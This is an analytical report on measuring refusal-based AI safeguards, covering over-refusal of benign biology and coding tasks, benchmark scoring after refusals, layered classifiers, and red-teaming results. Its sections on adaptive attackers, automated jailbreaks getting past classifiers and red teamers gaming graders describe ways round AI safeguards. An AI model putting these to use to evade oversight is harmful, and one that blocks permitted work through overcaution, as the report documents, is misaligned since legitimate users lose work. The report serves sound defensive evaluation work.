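The summaries of Anthropic's other cards are also hard to compare. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests. It reports that in cybersecurity tests with its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. Whether Sonnet 5 got better at telling the requests apart or only became more cautious depends on the size of each change.

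For the next pair of models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos. Fable has additional classifiers, which Anthropic says still block some benign uses, so a benign refusal rate measured on Mythos would probably understate how often Fable's users have benign requests blocked.

The distinction still matters for the newest versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organizations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A laboratory deciding whether to apply needs to know how often Fable blocks ordinary biology requests with its classifiers on, and how many different requests Anthropic used to measure that rate.

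## Performance on legitimate tasks with the defense switched on

A laboratory can't work out how much of its work will get done just from how often Fable refuses benign prompts. A false flag does little harm if the prompt goes to a weaker model that can answer it just as well, but a single one can also end a task that has been running for an hour. To measure these effects, an evaluator has to give the model legitimate tasks with the defense on and check the finished work.

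Li and colleagues report that guardrails around medical models reduced some failures but blocked requests in a brittle way and gave little safe help. Their benchmark consists of high-risk queries and, like any test made up only of dangerous requests, can't show how the guardrails would affect legitimate tasks such as a pharmacist's routine work.

Tests that use single benign prompts also miss flags that come only after the model has begun work. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on biology benchmarks. Most refusals on biosecurity tasks came almost immediately, but on the other benchmarks most came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. In 40% of these interrupted runs, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for gene-activity data.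 The data may have triggered the classifier. If so, the same instruction without the file would have passed a single-prompt test.

Refusal rates also varied with the software around the model. On one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. An evaluation of finished work therefore has to specify this software as part of the index test.

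Fallback can allow an interrupted task to continue, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* notes that rerouted requests still count toward the user's bill.

### How to score a refused task

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, testing organizations had to decide how to handle the tasks it refused. Artificial Analysis (2026) turned on fallback to Opus 4.8 and scored the final answer. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the tasks in the ten-benchmark Artificial Analysis index, and Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 64.9.

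Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of the high rate of refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

A third option is to leave out the refused questions. Vals AI's two scores bound the result, if both come from the same run. The score with the fallback model is 37.62 percentage points higher, so the fallback must have correctly answered that share of the questions, and Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. Fable 5 can't have refused more than 44.44%, because it got 55.56% right by itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

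| Scoring rule | GPQA Diamond | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers count | 93.18% | Accuracy for a user with fallback turned on |
| Refusals count as failures | 55.56% | Accuracy for a user without fallback |
| Refused questions left out | 89% to 100% | Accuracy on questions the defense lets through |

Medical researchers face the same choice with indeterminate results. A doctor ordering scans doesn't know in advance which patients' scans will be unreadable, so many researchers analyze everyone who was due to have the test, an approach called intention to diagnose. The first two rules in the table follow this approach because they keep every question in the denominator. They differ only in what the user does after a refusal, so an evaluator can reasonably publish both.

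Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers also helps. Both score zero under the second rule, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

The problem is harder in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), because the defense can switch models in the middle of a task. The benchmark contains more than 1,000 long professional tasks, developed with over 250 industry experts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

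GPT-5.5's results suggest that the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% is not due to the diverted tasks being harder. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks and 23.8% of those that Fable 5 apparently handled alone, so it did slightly better on the diverted ones. The share of tasks diverted is less clear. A share of 35% would give Fable 5 a combined pass rate of 21.0%, while a combined rate of 22.0% implies a share of about 15%. The 35% may count every task on which any attempt was affected.

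Developers' benchmark tables can mix rules for scoring tasks where safeguards intervene. In the results for Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that these tasks scored zero for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. In all other cases where safeguards intervened, an Opus model finished the task. Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores of both Fable models.

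The OSWorld rule may have changed a ranking, since Fable 5 scored 72.9% and the less restricted Opus 5 scored 75.4%. The AutomationBench rule affects the comparison between the two Fables, since Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% with fallback and Fable 5 scored 17.1% without it. Business tasks probably don't trigger biology or cybersecurity classifiers often, so most of that improvement is likely real, but readers would need the number of interventions to check.

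### Losses concentrated in a few fields

Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, although its GPQA score fell by 37.62 points under the same change. GPQA can therefore make up at most about 0.6% of the index, which is why the index barely moved.

Fallback rates also varied by subject. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In a separate post, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which tests professional work such as writing reports.

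The pattern continued with the September model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores under both rules:

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Fallback answers count | Tasks with fallback count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | not given | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The percentages work out to 32 successes in the 195 tasks with fallback (16%) and 28 in the other 67 (42%). The tasks with fallback may have been harder, but an engineer in this field would get the full model's help from start to finish on only about a quarter of all the tasks.

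The effect can be even more extreme in biology. LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark and refused all of the long tasks in LatchBio's collection, but never refused a task about model organisms such as mice or zebrafish. Some of LatchBio's tasks concern dangerous pathogens, so these refusals aren't all errors. Others involve interpreting disease-related changes in human DNA, where the danger is much less obvious.

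A defense may also refuse few or no legitimate tasks in a field that sounds risky. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos-grade hype* reports no safety refusals on 200 security-related coding tasks, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1.5%. The tasks involved writing safe code, which is less like an attack than many other kinds of security work. A count of refusals would also miss fallbacks, which Claude Code logs as a separate event.

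### One false flag in a long task

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and false alarms add up over these calls as they do over the life of an account. With independent errors and a false-positive rate of *f* per call, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Calls per task | *f* = 0.01% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
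| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

A rate of 0.1% looks excellent on single prompts, but it would interrupt about 18% of tasks that take 200 calls.

False alarms tend to cluster because the calls within a task share a subject and often the same files. Suppose 1,000 tasks make 200 calls each, and the defense wrongly flags 0.1% of calls, or about 200. Independent false alarms would interrupt about 181 tasks, but if they all fell on 20 biology tasks, ten in each, they would interrupt only those 20.

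Clustering therefore lowers the share of interrupted tasks but makes it much harder to finish an interrupted task by retrying it. If errors are independent, a user who restarts an interrupted task has an 82% chance of finishing it without a flag. In the biology tasks, where the defense flags 5% of calls, the chance of getting through 200 calls without a flag is roughly 1 in 30,000. An evaluator who knows only the rate per call can't tell whether errors are independent or clustered, and so needs to run whole tasks, some of them more than once.

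Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. It reports that the fallback model completed under 1% of turns, but 72% of runs had at least one such turn. If flags were independent and every run had the same length, these figures would imply at least 127 turns per run. Not all of these flags are false alarms, since the work resembles a kind of security analysis that Anthropic wants to restrict. In June, Anthropic reported no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the classifiers blocked the benchmark's central task.

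Published rates can be compared only if they use the same unit. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the fallback model produced about 4% of output tokens across its index for Fable 5.1. This can't be compared with the 8% of tasks affected for Fable 5, because a task can count as affected even when the fallback model wrote only a few lines.

The result also depends on what happens after a flag. On Toolathlon, a test of using office and business software, 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, which completed some or all of the work. The classifiers stopped four more attempts completely, and Anthropic counted those as failures. If all four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0% instead of 77.8%.

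### The same tasks with the defense on and off

None of these scoring rules shows how well the model would have done without the defense. The most direct way to find out is to run the same model on the same tasks with the defense on and then off, keeping everything else the same. Anthropic can do this because Fable and Mythos share weights. The comparison measures the effect of Fable's extra classifiers, but not any effect of the refusals trained into both models.

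The table gives results from Anthropic for the June models, except for the last row, which covers the September models. The last column shows the Opus model of the time working alone.

| Benchmark | Mythos (classifiers off) | Fable (classifiers on) | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
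| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

The classifiers made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro, which tests ordinary software repairs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has a wider range of technical tasks, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, losing about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus 4.8. Only 20.9% of attempts fell back to Opus. If those attempts had dropped from Mythos's average score to Opus's, the loss would have been about 1.1 points. The classifiers may have intervened mostly on tasks where Mythos had the largest advantage, or Opus may have performed worse when continuing another model's unfinished work.

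The loss could also be due to chance. If each side had 445 attempts and all were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.8 to 8.2 points. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 660 attempts for Mythos 5.1 and 990 for Fable 5.1, the interval runs from 0.3 to 9.9 points.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a defense is harmless. The first interval is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of eight points. Medical researchers deal with this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a cheaper or safer treatment is nearly as effective as the existing one. They decide beforehand the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and declare the new treatment non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below it.

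To apply this to a defense, suppose an evaluator sets a margin of 3 percentage points and runs 1,000 legitimate tasks both ways, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds with defense on | Fails with defense on |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with defense off | 820 | 30 |
| Fails with defense off | 15 | 135 |

The model completes 850 tasks with the defense off and 835 with it on, a loss of 1.5 points. Only the 45 tasks with different outcomes contribute to this difference. The model does worse with the defense on in 30 of them, and better in 15 because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Comparing the two outcomes on each task gives a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the defense meets the margin. Treating the two totals as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give an interval of −1.7 to 4.7 points, which is too wide to meet it.

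The defense in this example causes a measurable loss and still passes. One evaluator might insist on a margin of 1 point, while a developer worried about a catastrophe might accept 10. Stating the margin in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to fit the result.

A model could stay within a single margin for all tasks and still fail badly in one field. If 2% of the tasks concern biology, the model could fail all of them and lose at most 2 percentage points overall. An evaluator who cares about biologists needs a separate margin for biology tasks and enough of those tasks to test it.

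Outsiders usually can't switch a defense off, but they can sometimes compare a model's scores before and after its defenses change. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the original Fable 5 scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. Anthropic then withdrew the model and re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8%, still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%.

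Nearly all the loss was in debugging tasks that use a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks that involve building and connecting systems, the score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Scores on a separate benchmark of professional services work hardly changed, at 43.6% and 43.3%.

That pattern is consistent with the new classifier, which Mercor says flags more benign coding and debugging requests. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes to the model or its settings caused it. Mercor could test this explanation by checking in the logs whether the debugging tasks that newly failed were the ones that fell back to Opus 4.8.

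## Layered defenses, repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5's existing safeguards, and most AI products have several layers like this. The whole defense's error rates depend on each layer's error rates, how the product combines the layers' verdicts, and whether the layers make the same mistakes.

### Blocking on one flag or on two

Medical researchers combine tests in two basic ways. Two tests in series count as positive only if both are positive, while two tests in parallel count as positive if either one is. Software often runs its layers of defense one after another, but if any layer can block a request by itself, the defense follows the parallel rule.

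Suppose each of two layers has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks a request only when both layers flag it, sensitivity falls to 81% (90% × 90%) and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% (1% × 1%). If it blocks a request when either layer flags it, only 1% of harmful requests (10% × 10%) get past both layers, so sensitivity rises to 99%, but the false-positive rate also rises, to 1.99%, because either layer can wrongly flag a benign request.

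*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how their tests' results are related. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for layers that aren't independent. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the layers' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

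share of harmful requests that both miss = *m*₁·*m*₂ + *ρ*·√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

The same formula works for false alarms. Here are the results for the two layers in the example:

| Product blocks when | Correlation | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer flags | 0 | 99% | 1.99% |
| Either layer flags | 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.50% |
| Both layers flag | 0 | 81% | 0.01% |
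| Both layers flag | 0.5 | 85.5% | 0.51% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still catches 90% of all harmful requests but only 45% of those that the first layer missed. Under the stricter rule, a million benign requests would produce about 5,050 false alarms, compared with 100 if the layers were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second layer would change nothing under either rule.

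*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that caught 9 of 10 cancers. If a repeat test made independent mistakes, counting a positive on either test would raise the sensitivity to 99%. But the repeat test missed the same cancer, so the sensitivity stayed at 90%, while the false-positive rate rose from 9.9% to 13.6%. Ten cancers are too few to measure sensitivity well, but it is unsurprising that a tumor that bleeds too little for one test to detect also bleeds too little for the next.

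### Layers that miss the same requests

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) looked for shared mistakes in defenses that screen an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that a defense should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, nearly five times as many.

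Combining a judge with a different kind of layer worked better. On their own, 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. The rules and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. Only seven actions got past both, so Yang doesn't claim to have proved independence. The rules also missed 46 of 87 actions in a collection they weren't designed for, and a layer that weak adds little even if its mistakes are independent.

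Improving one layer may not improve the whole defense. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth. But the new rules caught no action that a group of three judges had missed, so they added nothing to a defense that already included those judges.

A layer can also look good because of how the evaluator counts its verdicts. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 9.8% if a referral doesn't count as catching the action and 1.4% if it does, but the lower figure is fair only for a product that has a reviewer.

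Layers can also affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, using 100 benign prompts. When they tested each safeguard separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full set led to refusals on 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused on its own. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the other safeguards evaluate.

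Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often attacks would succeed. For a version with six safeguards, the separate results implied that an automated attacker would succeed on 47% of harmful tasks, but it succeeded on 57%. These rates are far higher than a commercial product's would be, but the same problem could occur in one. Evaluators need to test the layers together to measure the error rates of a layered defense.

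### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, blocked a request if either the input or the output classifier flagged it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what each layer contributed, using prompts from a red-teaming program, in which people try to break a system so its developer can fix it. With only the model's trained refusals, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

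The full system gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the prompts, but a model with no safety training gave them to only 16%, so many of the prompts weren't working attacks. The system therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, not 99.5%. This was still a good result, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable.

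A more practical version covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.6), or about 19 more refusals. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. Chemists would have noticed them more than other users, because the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry questions and had a false-positive rate of 26% on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

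The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 saves computation by using two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a slower second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to reach a final verdict on those exchanges.

A high false positive rate is acceptable in the probe because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. If it did, the system would refuse 5.5% of traffic instead of 0.05%. A miss is more serious because the second stage doesn't check exchanges that the probe lets through. If the probe catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the full system can't catch more than 95%, however good the second classifier is. It therefore makes sense to give the probe a low threshold.

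HIV testing follows the same plan. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that clinics typically begin with a highly sensitive test and follow it with a highly specific one. Only people who test positive the first time need the second test, so it can be more expensive or take more work.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and took less compute. As with Yang's rules and judges, layers that worked in different ways were more useful together.

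The paper compares its 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. The 0.38% came from a classifier for chemical weapons only, tested on a small sample of older traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the first system, which covered a wider range of weapons, refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system refused about a third less than that.

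### Attackers who respond to the test

The main objection to the medical comparison is that attackers adapt much faster than diseases. A pathogen may evolve past a test over years, but someone whose request is blocked can reword it in seconds and keep whatever works. Sensitivity on a fixed set of harmful requests therefore depends on who wrote the requests, how hard they tried, and which defense they were trying to get past, as well as on the defense being tested.

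Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much a safeguard's performance can depend on the attacker. One automated attacker got past their strongest safeguard on 3% of harmful tasks, while another, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it on 19%. A different safeguard had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and benign prompts, which would be respectable for a medical test, but it blocked none of the prompts that an automated attacker had adjusted to get past it.

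A new defense can therefore look stronger than it is when tested on old attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran an improved classifier on prompts from their red-teaming program, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. But the participants had been working against the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues rightly warn that the result may not hold if people targeted the improved version.

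### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts even without learning from failed ones. If a defense has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of catching 100 in a row, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Raising the sensitivity to 99.9% lowers the attacker's chance to about 10% over 100 attempts, but it is still about 63% over 1,000.

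Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same blocked request 100 times may produce 100 blocks, in which case the calculation overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each block may succeed much more often than calculated.

One success may also be of little use to an attacker who needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example in which someone must complete 50 steps. With an unguarded model, the person has a 95% chance of completing each step, and so about an 8% chance of completing them all. With the classifiers, the chance per step falls to 77% on average, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about 0.0002%. The example leaves out retries, and a person who could retry each failed step would do far better.

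Limiting the number of attempts helps more than a small improvement in sensitivity. If a developer bans an account after three flags, and sensitivity is 99%, an attacker has about a 3% chance of getting a request through before the ban. Reaching a 63% chance would take about 33 accounts, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to open a new one.

Banning users after three flags instead of one also makes mistaken bans much rarer. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 benign requests has about an 8% chance of collecting three flags, if the errors are independent. Counting only flags from the same day would almost eliminate mistaken bans for a typical user, but a toxicologist who sends 20 requests a day and has 5% of them flagged would still have a 7.5% chance of being banned each day.

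Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring the attacker's effort. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each member obtains over time. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the experiment, so the developer instead tells members when they would have been banned and adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures, to their totals.

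The developer then estimates how much time real attackers would be willing to spend and how much harm they could do with the answers. These estimates rely heavily on expert judgment, and the paper describes a hypothetical developer. But "a skilled person needed 40 hours" is easier to connect to a real threat than "the defense caught 99% of our prompts". Under the proposal, the red team also continues its work after release so that the developer can respond to new attacks.

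### Counting vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues replaced sensitivity with the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red teamers found per thousand queries. An attack counted only if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. The intervals in this table are calculated from their counts, on the assumption that discoveries are independent.

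| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Early two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All the intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare systems directly. If the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier had the same true rate, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favor would occur by chance about 25% of the time. For the newest system, the figure is about 15%. The differences are in the direction Anthropic hoped for, but the counts are too small to establish an improvement.

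The red-teaming programs also differed. For the two-stage systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with scoring guides. Better guidance could help participants find vulnerabilities in fewer queries, while free access could encourage them to send more unsuccessful queries.

Anthropic's way of counting queries could also affect the vulnerability rate. It included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the program for something else. A stricter classifier would put more participants over that threshold and add their queries to the total. The rate could then fall even if red teamers found just as many vulnerabilities.

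This rate can't go into a two-by-two table. Treating 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries as misses would give a sensitivity of 99.998%, which would be meaningless because the other queries weren't all harmful requests that the defense caught. Some may have been harmless experiments, and others may have received a harmful answer without leading to an attack that worked on six questions. A vulnerability can also be reused, so even if finding it takes thousands of queries, the next thousand could all succeed.

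Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found only one vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. A clean result needs caution because one group of testers can miss attacks that others find. In the bounty program for the previous, two-stage system, nobody found an attack that made it answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

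### What still works from medicine

The diagnostic methods described earlier for measuring false positives apply almost unchanged to benign requests, because someone like a nurse asking about a drug overdose isn't trying to set off the classifier. People's questions change over time, and some users reword a request after a refusal, but repeating the measurement can account for both.

A fixed set of harmful requests is still useful for comparing versions of a defense and for measuring how it handles people who make one blunt request and give up. But the resulting sensitivity is not a sound basis for predicting what a determined attacker will achieve. That requires stress-testing the complete product and reporting how many people took part, their skills, the hours they spent, what they knew about the defense, and what they stood to gain.

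Stress tests still need a good reference standard, because attackers may also adapt to the grader. In the 2025 program, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the automated scoring. Long answers full of general technical detail could collect enough points to count as harmful, though many were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers. Unless experts read a sample of the successful attacks, a developer could spend months fixing a defense when the problem is in the grader.

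## A reporting checklist for refusal-based defenses

Readers can spot a faulty grader, a convenient threshold or a missing group of users only if the evaluation reports how responses were graded, how the threshold was chosen and which users were included. STARD lists details of this kind for medical studies to report, and most of its items apply to refusals with little change.

### Items translated from STARD

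The table groups the STARD 2015 items and uses the EQUATOR Network's numbering. Numbers after "AI" refer to items that appear only in the STARD-AI checklist. Every row is a direct translation of a medical item, except for adverse events, which need a looser interpretation.

| STARD item | Equivalent for a refusal-based defense | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract (1, 2) | Rates for both kinds of error, and the kind of requests behind each | A headline detection rate that hides over-refusal |
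| Intended use and role (3; AI 15d) | The products, users and harms covered, what a flag triggers, and which other layers are active | Crediting a classifier with attacks that the model would have refused anyway |
| Objectives and timing (4, 5) | The error rates the developer would accept, written down before the first run | Choosing the standard of success to fit the result |
| Sources and selection (6–9; AI 11) | Product, dates, languages, exclusions, and whether the sampling was random | Presenting a rate on hand-picked prompts as the rate for users |
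| Index test (10a; AI 13, 14, 15b) | Exact versions of the model, classifier, instructions and surrounding software, and the sources of training data | Testing one version and shipping another, or testing on training examples |
| Cut-off (12a) | How the developer set the threshold, on which data, and whether this came before the results | Picking the threshold that flatters the test set |
| Reference standard (10b, 11, 12b; AI 12) | The definition of harmful, who or what applied it, their expertise and their agreement | Mistaking labeling errors for errors by the defense |
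| Blinding (13a, 13b) | Whether labelers saw the defense's verdict or the model's reply | Labels that follow the verdict |
| Analysis and sample size (14, 18) | The number of different requests, and the treatment of repeats | Counting five answers to one prompt as five prompts |
| Indeterminate results (15) | Separate counts of partial answers, fallbacks and delays | Moving half-answers to whichever category looks better |
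| Missing results (16) | Counts of timeouts, unreadable answers and requests without a label | Dropping awkward cases |
| Variability and error analysis (17; AI 23) | Error rates by subject, language and kind of user, planned or exploratory | An average that hides a badly served group |
| Flow diagram (19) | Numbers of requests collected, excluded, tested, labeled and analyzed | Reviewing only flagged requests without saying so |
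| Baseline characteristics (20; AI 28, 29) | Topics, lengths and share of harmful requests, compared with real traffic | Applying a test-set result to a different product |
| Severity (21a) | Harmful requests by seriousness and by degree of disguise | Sensitivity that rests on blunt requests |
| Alternative diagnoses (21b) | Benign requests by what makes them resemble harmful ones | Specificity that rests on requests no defense would flag |
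| Time interval (22) | Changes of policy or software between the verdict and the label | Judging an old verdict by a new rule |
| Cross tabulation (23) | Counts for every combination of verdict and label | Percentages that nobody can check |
| Estimates and precision (24) | Both error rates, with 95% confidence intervals | Reading chance as progress |
| Adverse events (25) | Harm to people wrongly refused | Treating every false alarm as a minor delay |
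| Limitations and implications (26, 27) | The uses for which the results are and aren't evidence | Stretching a result to new products or attackers |
| Registration, protocol and interests (28–30; AI 39, 40) | A dated plan, who paid, who gains from high or low refusal rates, and whether outsiders can audit stored outputs | Publishing only the favorable tests |
| Ethics (AI 6, 35) | Permission to read users' conversations, and fairness to different groups | Invading users' privacy to measure their refusals |

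Item 21b, on alternative diagnoses, applies most directly to over-refusal. Under it, a study of a cancer test has to report how many of the people without cancer had another condition, and which one. An evaluation of a biology classifier would have to report how many of the benign requests were ordinary chat and how many concerned, for example, food poisoning, vaccine design or pesticides. Reporting only that 5,000 benign prompts were tested wouldn't be enough. The item covers only the number in each group, so an evaluator should combine it with item 17 and give each group's false-positive rate too.

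Item 25 covers harm from carrying out the test, such as bleeding after a biopsy. Harm from a wrong result is normally a separate matter, because a doctor decides what to do with the result. But a refusal-based defense acts on its result automatically, so an abandoned job or a mistaken account ban is a direct effect of running it. The reference standard can also cause harm, since people who label harmful requests may have to read disturbing material.

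The cross tabulation matters because readers often can't rebuild it from other figures. Antonijevic and colleagues describe an AI system that checked 620 scans for bleeding in the brain. It flagged 122, 105 of them correctly, but the publication doesn't report how many of the other 498 scans showed bleeding. If 5 did, the system's sensitivity was 95%. If 105 did, it was 50%. The specificity would be about 97% in the first case and 96% in the second, so knowing the approximate specificity would hardly help a reader work out how many scans with bleeding the system missed.

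### Four items that STARD lacks

The next four items are additions, with no direct counterpart in STARD.

| Added item | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random-traffic false-positive rate | The share of benign requests flagged in a random sample of real traffic | Using difficult prompts to predict the total number of false alarms |
| Benign-task results | Success on whole legitimate tasks with the defense on and off | Missing flags that come halfway through the work |
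| Precision over a range of prevalence | The share of flags that would be correct at several plausible prevalences | Assuming that flags are as reliable in traffic as on a balanced test set |
| Adaptive testing | The attackers' number, skills, hours, knowledge, incentives and successes | Treating detection of old attacks as protection against new ones |

Medical studies have less need for these items. A study that enrolls every eligible patient who comes to a clinic already measures false positives in the right population, at roughly the right prevalence. Safety researchers usually build their test sets by hand, so they have to measure false positives and prevalence separately. STARD-AI comes close to the random-traffic item with its question about whether the target condition is distributed in the dataset as expected in the intended population, but a paper can answer that without giving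 a false-positive rate. Unlike a diagnostic test, a refusal can also stop a user's work halfway through, and an attacker can reword a refused request and try again.

### Four publications against the checklist

The next table applies the checklist to four publications discussed earlier: Cunningham and colleagues' January 2026 classifier paper, Anthropic's August 2026 post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench, and Tehabsim and colleagues' *Beyond AUROC*. The August post is a product announcement, so readers should not expect it to include a flow diagram. All four explain their purpose, so the table omits that item.

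| Item | Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic | Weidener and colleagues | Tehabsim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and selection | Dates and product for traffic, rules for counting red teamers' queries | Own products, in outline | Public databases, fixed rules | Named collections, overlaps removed |
| Version and threshold | Model versions, calibration rule for most systems | Model names | Model names and settings, but companies' filters aren't visible | Software version, seeds, calibration rule |
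| Reference standard | AI grading of attacks, no labels for traffic | Bands of harm, no labeling procedure | Official lists for prompts, AI judges for answers | Origin of each prompt, some automatic labels |
| Blinding | Not described | Not described | Prompt labels fixed before testing | Prompt labels fixed before testing |
| Indeterminate and missing results | Not described | Not described | Five answer labels, six lost trials | Detectors give scores, so no partial answers |
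| Severity or disguise of harmful requests | One field, no breakdown | Bands, no counts | Risk tiers, plus 15 plainly dangerous prompts | Twelve families of attack |
| Benign look-alikes | Mentioned, no figure | Examples, no rates | Main subject | Collection named, no rate |
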